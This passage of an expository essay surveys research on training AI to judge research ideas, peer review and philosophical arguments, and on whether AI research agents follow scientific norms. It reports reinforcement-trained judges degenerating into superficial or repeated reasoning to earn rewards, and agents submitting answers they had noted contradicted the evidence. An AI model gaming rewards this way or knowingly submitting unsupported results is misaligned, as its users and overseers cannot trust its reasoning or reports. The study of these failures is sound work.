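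Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs from language processing, with five researchers judging each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Counting only the best researcher's judgements on each topic would raise the human total to 27, but Wen and colleagues could identify the best only after seeing the answers. The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of these ideas. Random guessing would do at least as well on these 33 pairs about 8 per cent of the time.

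There is less evidence that the skill carries over to other fields. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the results of language-processing benchmarks. It was right on 77 per cent of new pairs of ideas from the same field, compared with 61 per cent for GPT-5 without special training. It scored 63 per cent on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, but only 46 per cent on benchmarks from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. That is below the 50 per cent a model would score by picking an idea at random and sticking to it when the order changed. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* tested models on the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right 14 to 26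 per cent of the time, and human experts about 20 per cent.

### Right verdicts, poor reasons

The training labels in these experiments record which idea won but not why. Wen and colleagues tried to add the reasons by having GPT-4.1 write its reasoning for the training pairs and keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer. Fine-tuning on this reasoning gave 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent from the labels alone. Explanations had helped the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, but those explanations were true. GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time, so a worthless argument had a roughly even chance of reaching the right answer and being kept.

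Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, rewarding the model when its reasoning ended in a correct verdict. One version scored 67 per cent on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, higher than any of their others. But its reasoning often shrank to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent", even though the descriptions gave no dates. Another version stopped writing reasons partway through training. When Mule and colleagues penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before giving its verdict.

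A verdict of this kind could still help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first, but it is much less useful to the person whose idea the model has rejected, because that person needs to know what to change.

### Citations as a reward

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used only reinforcement learning, with no imitation stage, although they started from models already trained as assistants. The model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same subfield and about the same date, reasons about them, and predicts which has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This still resembles imitation, because the model learns to reproduce the field's verdict, though it produces its own reasoning.

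After training on up to 720,341 such pairs, the best model's accuracy rose from 70 to 83 per cent, and it did equally well on papers published after the training period. It also became better at predicting which of two papers had received higher review scores (from 77 to 88 per cent) and more attention online (from 78 to 86 per cent). The different verdicts evidently have something in common. That could be quality, but an exciting topic would also attract citations, attention and favourable reviews. Tong and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation by matching papers on topic, and separately on author and institution. Their two main models still improved by 8 to 12 percentage points.

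Even so, the model's reasons concern how a paper will be received. In one case it correctly picked a paper about an optimisation method over one about generating training data, partly because optimisation algorithms have a "more enduring nature". That may be a good reason to expect citations, but it doesn't show whether either paper's results are correct. An abstract rarely contains enough detail to check that.

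Tong and colleagues then used a citation-trained judge to train a second model that proposes research ideas. The second model writes $G$ ideas in response to the same paper, and the judge compares every pair. The reward for idea $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of idea } i}{G-1}.$$

Three other language models chose the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5 per cent of the time. But a model trained with a judge that had never learned from citations won 73 per cent of its comparisons, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they work.

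In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) prefer publication decisions to citations as a training label, because citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections.

### How much reviewers agree

Decisions to publish are also noisy. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of these papers, with an acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent. If both had accepted papers at random, they would have disagreed on

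$$2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773 \approx 35.1 \text{ per cent}.$$

By the same figures, about 11.2 per cent of the papers ($0.227 - 0.230/2 = 0.112$) were accepted by both committees. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had only about a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. A similar experiment at the same conference in 2014 had much the same result (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

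A program that rejected everything would agree with a committee 77.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the committees agreed with each other. Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to judge an automatic reviewer.

But the committees' verdicts do contain information. A paper had about a 15 per cent chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had rejected it, compared with 49 per cent if the other had accepted it. A student that learns from thousands of decisions can average out the luck in each one and pick up what the committees have in common, which will include any prejudices they share.

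Gong and colleagues' results fit this account. They fine-tuned models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a social-science paper. The best models were right 55 to 85.5 per cent of the time, depending on the field, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In management, the best model scored 59 per cent. Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, about three of whom judged each paper. Their majority vote was right 42 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Training on labels alone again worked better than reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which reached 40 per cent.

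Gong and colleagues removed the methods and results from the descriptions, so everyone judged only the research question and the theory behind it. Choosing a good question is an important part of research, and the models may have learned something about it. But they predicted the journals' verdicts this well without any information about how the researchers tested their ideas.

### A good prediction and a bad control group

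An invented example shows how little a model may gain from checking the methods. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 reports of trials like the one of the tutoring program, of which 400 are well written and on a popular topic and 600 are not. A tenth of the reports of each kind have a flawed control group, perhaps because its pupils came from weaker schools. Reviewers reject all the flawed reports. They accept 75 per cent of the sound reports of the first kind (270) and 10 per cent of the sound reports of the second kind (54).

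A model that uses only topic and presentation predicts that reviewers will accept the first group and reject the second. It is right about 270 accepted reports and 546 rejected ones, an accuracy of 81.6 per cent. It wrongly predicts acceptance for all 40 of the well-written reports with a flawed control group. A model that also detected every such flaw would be right about those 40 too, raising its accuracy to 85.6 per cent. Checking control groups therefore adds four percentage points if reviewers never miss a flaw. If they miss half of the flaws and treat those reports as sound, the two models score 82.8 and 83.8 per cent, so checking adds only one point.

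Real predictors of acceptance can also get most of their accuracy from surface features. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies a three-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the decisions of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model rates the accepted one higher 72 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that uses word frequencies and counts of things such as figures, equations and citations does so 70 per cent of the time, although it cannot follow an argument. The two models' rankings of papers were also similar, with a correlation of 0.73. Yang and Wang then rewrote single paragraphs without changing their content, and found no detectable agreement between the models on which rewrites improved a paper. The changes in score were small, but the result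 shows that two systems can predict the same verdicts while giving higher scores to different changes.

### Learning from the reviews themselves

Reviews might teach more than decisions do, because a reviewer has to say what is wrong with a paper. *PRISM* (2026) compared several automatic reviewers with people on papers from three conferences. Two systems fine-tuned on reviews, CycleReviewer and SEA, found fewer flaws, both major and minor, than the human reviewers did. A third, DeepReview, found critical flaws about as often as people did. But every system, however few flaws it found, was almost perfect at listing the major ones before the minor ones. All of them had learned the form of a review, as the imitators of ChatGPT had learned the form of its answers, but only some had learned much about finding flaws.

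*ScholarPeer* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports errors by DeepReview too. It tested a DeepReview model with 14 billion parameters and found that its reviews often criticised a paper for omitting parameters that the paper stated. The reviews also missed earlier work that undermined a paper's claim to be new.

Close agreement with human scores would not rule out such errors. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared scores from language models without this special training to those of human reviewers. It measured agreement as one minus the difference between two scores, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.882, higher than the 0.835 for one human reviewer compared with the others. But a program can do well on this measure without telling good papers from bad ones. If people give three papers average scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a program that gives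 every paper 0.5 has an average agreement of 0.93.

A more direct test is to damage a paper's reasoning and see whether the reviewer notices. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) did this with nearly 150 full papers and found that the reviewers failed to notice. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants a realistic flaw in the design of a published experiment and tests whether models can detect it. Human reviewers compare the original and altered designs, choose the sounder one, then judge whether the flaw is real and matters.

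Researchers could also train models on pairs like these, as Vompa and Tammet did with edited logic problems. But people would have to think of the flaws to plant, and the models might not learn to find any others.

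## Imitating a philosopher

If a reviewer misses a bad control group, someone can rerun the trial and show the mistake, but no one can check an argument about free will that way. So although philosophers have left plenty of text for a network to copy, it is harder to say what the network has learned from them, or even what it should have learned.

### The Dennett model

The best-known attempt imitated Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, on his writings. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, they collected four answers from the model, without selecting the better ones, and asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

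The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had predicted 80. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The other 98 people, ordinary research participants asked to find the answer by an "actual human philosopher", did little better than guessing. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

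Having four machine answers to each human one makes the experts look worse than they were. The model's answers shared the other 49 per cent of the experts' choices, or about 12 per cent each, so experts chose Dennett's answer about four times as often as the average answer from the model. If the same ratio held in a straight choice between two answers, they would pick Dennett's with a probability of

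$$\frac{0.51}{0.51 + 0.49/4} \approx 0.81.$$

This is only a rough average, since some of the model's answers were much more convincing than others.

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors stressed that they had not run a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine at length. Their judges saw short, finished answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Although the experiment didn't test reasoning, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, cites it to support the claim that the models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning", at least for non-specialists.

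### What the judges were judging

Sounding like a philosopher, predicting what one would say and judging whether an argument is good are separate skills. Dennett held, roughly, that something has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a reliable way to predict its behaviour. Suppose someone asks whether a chess computer believes that its queen is in danger. A witty, conversational denial that machines can have beliefs might sound like Dennett, but it would get his view wrong. A flat two-line answer could state his view correctly without sounding like him. Judging the argument could start with noticing that a thermostat might also count as a believer by this standard, and considering whether that is a reason to reject the standard. A model could do this well even if Dennett would have disagreed with its verdict.

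The experiment mainly measured whether the model sounded like Dennett. Experts could also rule out an answer because it stated a view he didn't hold, so their results are also some evidence of how well the model predicted his views. But nobody scored the answers for whether they gave his position, and the prose may have led an expert to choose an answer that got it wrong. The experiment did not measure judgement, because Dennett's own answer counted as the correct choice even if one of the model's contained a better argument.

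A cleaner test of prediction would be to train a model without a philosopher's later papers and then ask it what positions the philosopher takes in them. Even a perfect score would not show that the model has good judgement, because a model that always predicted Dennett's positions correctly would repeat whatever mistakes he made.

### No answer key

To train a model to judge arguments, developers need labels showing which arguments or conclusions are right. A program can supply these labels for logic problems, but in philosophy the easiest substitute is a vote on which ones are right.

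Scientific realism is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 72.35 per cent of the 1,689 who answered this question accepted or leaned toward realism, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 15.04 per cent accepted or leaned toward anti-realism, and 14.21 per cent gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100 because a few people endorsed both views.)

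A student trained on the majority's answer would learn to write "realism". It could bring its loss to zero without ever meeting an argument. Training on the individual answers would be slightly more informative, because the student would learn how opinion divides. If we count only those who endorsed a single view, and put everyone else under "other", the lowest possible loss is

$$-(0.715\ln 0.715 + 0.143\ln 0.143 + 0.142\ln 0.142) \approx 0.79.$$

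The student reaches this by memorising three percentages. Philosophical skill could not lower it further unless the input also contained information about the person answering.

Neither kind of label helps the student assess the pessimistic induction, the argument that our successful theories will probably turn out to be false because many successful theories of the past did. A realist may think this is the best objection to realism, and an anti-realist may think it is a poor argument for a true conclusion, but labels that record only the conclusion omit these judgments.

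The majority view also depends on who is asked. *Scientific Realism in the Wild* (Beebe and Dellsén, 2020) surveyed researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. The historians and philosophers of science tended to express more anti-realist views than the natural scientists. Agreement with the definition of realism given by Bas van Fraassen, a leading anti-realist, did not correlate with agreement with more standard definitions, so two people who both tick "realism" may be accepting different claims.

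On other questions there is no majority to copy. In the PhilPapers survey, 37 per cent of the philosophers supported the most popular account of causation, that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. A student that always gave this answer would be giving one that most of them did not endorse. Philosophers also disagree about whether a theory gains more support from a result it predicted than from one it was built to fit, and about whether every explanation has to name a cause.

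Philosophers also disagree about method. About 71 per cent of respondents considered conceptual analysis useful or important, and 12 per cent did not. For philosophy based on intuitions, the figures were 49 and 29 per cent. For experimental philosophy, which often surveys ordinary people about their intuitions, they were 33 and 36 per cent.

Philosophers' opinions also change. They once widely accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to have knowledge. For example, a person might read the correct time from a clock that stopped twelve hours earlier. By 2020 only 24 per cent of respondents favoured the old analysis. A student trained on the majority's answers in 1960 would have learned the old analysis but not how to find a case like Gettier's.

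### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose grading arguments when there is no answer key for the conclusions. They call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by debating. They think arguments about such questions are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when the grader knows what has already been said.

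Their example is a debate about utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being. Alice defends it. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about cases such as killing one person to save five, or that it has problems when the amount of well-being is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that both objections are sensible, and that the one about infinity is almost irrelevant if Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases. Cooper and colleagues point out that textbooks mostly teach arguments, and that both sides of a debate often recognise the same arguments as important even though the debate never ends.

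One dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Expert raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the point it attacked was to the text, how strongly it countered that point and whether its claims were correct. They then gave each critique an overall score.

One of the texts claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers, following David Hume, consider impossible:

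1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is a fact about Aunt Dahlia that anyone can accept without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. According to another critique, the "ought" is in premise 2, because her moral beliefs can't all be true unless people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three raters gave the critique of premise 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the critique of premise 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. The two critiques begin with almost the same words, so a judge would have to follow the argument to tell them apart.

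Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Its written reasoning included the decisive point, that the premise only describes a belief, but this was followed by the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt prevented only some of these failures.

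### How firm the labels are

Agreement about bad arguments seems to give more reliable labels than agreement about conclusions, at least where somebody can point to the mistake. Raters with different views of Hume can agree that the critique of premise 1 fails. Labels are less reliable when raters judge how much a sound point matters. One critique of a text recommending approval voting, where voters may choose as many candidates as they like, argues that voters would still have to think strategically. All four raters considered it almost entirely correct, but their scores for its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Some of this spread arose because raters divided similar overall judgments differently between strength and centrality. One rater gave it 0.94 for strength and 0.34 for centrality, and another gave it 0.67 and 0.50. The products, 0.32 and 0.34, are nearly the same, so Cooper and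 colleagues advise using only the product.

Some of the remaining disagreement is philosophical. They note that Bob's objection, which appeals to the case of killing one to save five, will always rely on intuition. Its strength depends on how much weight intuitions deserve, a question of method that divided philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. People who disagree about a conclusion can therefore also disagree about how strong the arguments are.

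The dataset also depends heavily on one person's judgement. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the five other raters supplied 512 ratings between them. The three people who agreed about Aunt Dahlia all co-authored the dataset, so they may share assumptions that other philosophers don't. When raters differed widely, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating. Cooper also reviewed her biggest disagreements with the best AI judges. This probably caught some errors, but it could also have moved a few labels closer to the ratings of the models that the dataset is meant to test.

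A model trained on the ratings could also take the shortcut of recognising who wrote each critique, which Cooper and colleagues suspect would not be difficult. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The researchers made the dataset harder by adding critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed.

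### How well current models judge

To compare models, they checked whether each ranked the critiques of a text in the same order as Cooper did. If $h_i$ is her overall score for critique $i$ and a text has $N$ possible pairs of critiques, a model's error on that text is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrongly ordered pairs}} |h_i - h_j|.$$

Ranking the two Aunt Dahlia critiques the wrong way round would add 1 to the sum, because Cooper scored them 0 and 1. Swapping two critiques that she scored 0.3 and 0.35 would add only 0.05. By this measure, models that were more capable in general also judged arguments better. Letting a model reason at length in writing first usually did not improve its judgement, though such reasoning has helped greatly with mathematics.

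Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 freely downloadable models compare pairs of arguments for their logic, their rhetoric and their contribution to a debate. The best match with human judges came from Llama-70B, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}.$$

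If people preferred each of the two arguments about equally often, a kappa of 0.493 would mean the model agreed with them about 75 per cent of the time. The strongest models of 2026 might well do better, since Ocampo and colleagues tested only open models.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates the answers of today's models above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students. That is higher than the results above might suggest, but it is one reader's impression, and readers have overrated fluent prose before, as they did with models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

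### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, doubts that we could tell whether a network had learned to do philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) describes philosophy as what we do with questions that we have no established method for answering. He compares it to a machine that can revise its output any number of times. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final output is right, but someone watching it never knows whether the current output is final. Similarly, there may always be another counterargument in a philosophical debate, whereas a proof can end a mathematical one.

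Dai sees two problems with training a network to copy the machine from all its observable behavior. The machine may have internal states that nobody can observe, and people who don't understand how the machine works have no good way to check that the copy will reach the same answers.

He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. He thinks a network might learn to evaluate arguments, and a program could then search for the ones the network rated highest. But there are too few examples to learn how to propose arguments from, and the changes in a philosopher's outlook aren't visible. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that a system without these two parts would be safe in the long run.

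Dai's division shows what the existing data leave out. Cooper and colleagues' ratings are examples of evaluating. Dennett's books contain arguments he proposed and kept, but rarely the ones he dropped. Neither source records how a philosopher's standards changed. An AI that learns from these records is in a similar position to the imitator that couldn't see the information the expert had used to find the prize.

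Parts of Dai's essay are out of date. Models can now propose any number of arguments, though many are weak. Dai also wrote that machine-learning systems extrapolate "in an essentially random way" from unfamiliar inputs, but Lampinen and colleagues' network made good use of a causal link that none of its training examples contained. The problem of checking remains, because their test depended on knowing the right answer.

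A commenter under the essay suggested building a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning held back from training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, we could begin to trust them. Dai replied that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that we wouldn't test because we don't yet know they exist. Agreement is also weak evidence if the models learned from the same texts, because they may have learned the same shortcut. For example, a hundred networks that all looked for the word "linked" in medical reports would agree almost perfectly.

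Another commenter argued that progress on particular problems has to come first, because we would already have to know a great deal about a philosophical problem to know that running some program would solve it. The commenter added that walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk. Dai answered that people can already do philosophy, if slowly, and that a general method may be easier to understand than a hard case. For example, an AI with a good decision theory could solve a decision problem that its designers found baffling. But this assumes that the designers can recognise a good decision theory. Those who answered the PhilPapers question on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle that separates the two main theories, were divided, with 39 per cent favouring one choice and 31 per cent the other.

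In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai has since discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in programming, mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect such a lag, because it works best where a program can score the answer.

### Carlsmith on extending a concept

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, is more hopeful. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) treats philosophy largely as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher proposes an analysis, such as "knowledge is justified true belief", tests it against intuitions about cases, and revises the analysis or the intuitions until they fit. An AI will have to do something similar when it meets situations its training didn't cover.

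His main example is manipulation. Everyone agrees that brainwashing is manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is a less clear case. An AI that could predict exactly how a person would respond to each possible phrasing would face cases that no human adviser has faced. It couldn't always settle these cases by asking the person, because its wording of the question might determine the answer.

Carlsmith wants AIs to extend such concepts in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls this human-like philosophy rather than correct philosophy because some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively right answer. If so, teaching it might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

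If Carlsmith is right that the standard for good philosophy is partly a human practice, then examples of that practice are evidence of the standard. This gives imitation an advantage it lacks in science, where a belief can be wrong about the world however many scientists share it. The evidence is still imperfect, because people's recorded judgements are often not the ones they would endorse on reflection, and different people might endorse different ones. Carlsmith accepts that developers would have to decide whose reflection counts.

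He separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it, and considers disposition the main challenge. He argues that sufficiently advanced AIs will have the capability, because a system that is better than humans at everything is better at this too. That is true by definition, but it leaves open when the capability will arrive, and he grants that the timing could matter. The distinction is also useful for present systems. A language model can write as a follower of Dennett or as one of his critics, but we can't tell from its skill at both how it will reason when nobody has asked for either.

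Carlsmith agrees with Dai that philosophy is hard to check, perhaps harder than any other subject. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, and engineers can try out a safety argument where little is at stake. Philosophers never get such feedback on ethics, and a consensus among them may be mistaken. But Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve philosophy, or even know how they would, before they build advanced AI. In his view, they need to handle the next few steps well. An AI whose concept of honesty differs slightly from ours may still behave honestly in the cases that matter.

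He first suggests training on excellent human examples. Most academic papers consist of broad theoretical arguments, and he would rather use records of people extending a principle to a new case as it comes up. Developers could also have people grade reasoning that those people couldn't have produced themselves, and study where AIs end up when given time to reflect on their own principles. The essay proposes this work but doesn't report any results.

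On LessWrong, a reader asked Carlsmith whether he sees a pause in AI development as the ideal and this work as a substitute for it. A more unusual comment, on his own site, was purportedly written by a Claude model running autonomously. The commenter claims that its disposition to philosophise grew out of persistent memory and a demanding relationship, and concedes that it can't tell whether its philosophy is human-like or merely "human-like-shaped". Readers can't tell from the comment either, though it is fluent and on topic, like the best of the Dennett model's answers.

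### Climbing above the teacher

Bentham's Bulldog answers doubts like Dai's by pointing to human beings. People know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old. Evolution didn't select for getting such questions right, so philosophical ability must have come with a more general ability to reason, and something similar could happen in machines. He puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

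One of his proposals is for philosophers to grade AIs until the AIs become somewhat better at philosophy than their graders. Those AIs could then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. The graders would reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views. He admits that the process might lead to several different philosophies, if the best possible Kantian is no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian.

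Each rung of the ladder depends on its grader. If Claude Opus 4 had graded the critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, it would have rewarded the next model for making the mistake about premise 1. Later models may not make that mistake, but the ladder is meant to continue past the point where people could notice the remaining mistakes.

Bentham's Bulldog finds another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, more promising. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving different weights to intuition and simplicity. They would test which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust its answers in philosophy. The plan works only if the way of reasoning that does best on checkable questions also does well on philosophical ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it may not, since moral questions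 in particular might depend on starting with the right intuitions.

Cooper and colleagues' results are mixed. More capable models judged arguments better, which suggests that some general skill carries over. But extended written reasoning, which helps most on problems with checkable answers, usually brought no improvement. A proper test of Shulman's idea would compare models that differed only in how they reasoned, whereas these models also differed in size and training.

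## Whether AI research agents follow scientific norms

Developers now give language models whole inquiries to conduct, not just single steps such as choosing a question or judging an argument, and they call such a model and its scaffold a research agent. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs by these agents in eight fields. They concluded that the agents can carry out scientific procedures but do not reason as scientists should.

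The study used three language models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Newer models now outperform all three. The developers of these three models had also trained them by methods other than imitation, so the study can show whether the agents followed scientific norms, but not how much of their behaviour came from imitation.

### Identifying unknown ions

One of the eight fields is a chemistry exercise from introductory courses, in which the agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution. It can add reagents, separate out any solid that forms, heat the mixture, measure its acidity or hold a sample in a flame. A program calculates the result of each step from thermodynamic data and reports the colours and solids. The agent has a limited amount of the solution, so it can't try everything.

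Suppose the sample contains either silver or lead. Hydrochloric acid produces a white solid in both cases, so if an agent stops there and answers "silver", its answer fits the evidence but it has not ruled out lead. Ammonia would settle the question because it dissolves only the silver compound. If the solid remains, the agent should reject silver.

The easiest version of the exercise has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has at least 15, some of which react in similar ways. An answer counts only if the whole list is right. In the better of its two scaffolds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60 per cent of trials on the easiest version and 28 per cent on the hardest. The figures were 16 and 2 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, and 6 and 0 per cent for GPT-4o. The agents did much better when the task had a set procedure. In at least one scaffold, each of the three models succeeded every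 time at building a computer model of a molecule on a catalyst's surface.

### Turning a transcript into a graph

To find out how the agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 transcripts. In their scheme, a hypothesis is a claim that the agent might revise, a test is an action that seeks information, evidence is the result, and a judgement is the agent's interpretation of that evidence. An update replaces one hypothesis with another. A commitment is a refusal to revise an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support.

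Claude then linked the steps. In the silver example, the hypothesis "silver" leads to the ammonia test, which produces the evidence that the solid remains. This evidence contradicts the hypothesis and prompts an update to "lead". A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to any test. The table shows the percentage of transcripts with each pattern.

| Pattern | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
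|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent never used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A hypothesis that it never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis revised | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

(One passage in the paper's appendix conflicts with the table. It puts revision after refutation at only 4 per cent for Claude and 1 per cent for GPT-4o.)

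Some transcripts show agents disregarding evidence they had. One agent, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, proposed a structure that implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway. Another agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting the list.

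### What the percentages count

The figure of 68 per cent is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that agents ignored 68 per cent of their evidence, because a single unused result is enough to put a transcript in this group. If an agent makes 15 observations and has a 93 per cent chance of using each one, the probability that it leaves at least one unused is

$$1 - 0.93^{15} \approx 0.66.$$

Every response from a tool also counted as evidence, even the reply to a routine command such as copying a file. This may be why the rate was higher for tasks with a set procedure (82 per cent) than for those that required the agent to form hypotheses (60 per cent). GPT-OSS-120B was usually the least successful model in the scaffold that produced these transcripts, yet it has the lowest rate in the table, perhaps because it gathered little evidence that it could ignore.

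The figure of 26 per cent has a different problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. It is more useful to compare how often agents revised a refuted hypothesis with how often they let a contradiction stand. Claude revised in 41 per cent of its transcripts and let a contradiction stand in 23 per cent. For GPT-4o the figures were 21 and 24 per cent. So Claude's record is much better than the headline figure suggests, though still poor. Ríos-García and colleagues say that better models do not reason correspondingly more scientifically, but Claude, the best of the three models, revised refuted hypotheses about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B.

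The rarity of convergent evidence is harder to explain away, although it isn't always a fault. In the ion exercise, one decisive test can be enough, and confirming the result with a second test would use up the sample.

There are also doubts about the labels. Three experts reviewed Claude's labels and links on 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them. The experts agreed with one another 92.6 per cent of the time, but each accepted nearly everything, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance, and their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50 per cent, which gives 0.853. Cohen's kappa does understate agreement when almost every label is right. But the low value also means that the experts seldom objected to the same labels, so we can learn little from their review about the doubtful cases.

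The experts also seem to have reviewed only the labels and links that Claude supplied, not the links it left out, and evidence without a link counts as unused. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read the transcripts 20 messages at a time, and runs of the ion exercise averaged 39 messages, so it could have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. Both the instructions and the 20-message limit would make the agents look more careless than they were.

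Finally, it is unclear how people would score. Ríos-García and colleagues say that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the task, but they report rates only for AI agents. People are not always careful experimenters either. A third of the adults in Samiei and colleagues' blicket test failed under the AND rule, and a chemistry student's notebook, labelled the same way, would probably also contain some unused observations and untested guesses.

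### The model and the scaffold

Each model worked in two scaffolds. To compare the influence of model and scaffold, Ríos-García and colleagues first gave the models multiple-choice questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each field requires. They estimated each model's ability, $\theta$, from the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is 1 and a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, it has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly.

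They then used these abilities, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that their statistical model explained. The field and the version of the task accounted for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. They conclude that developers can't fix the agents' reasoning by improving scaffolds.

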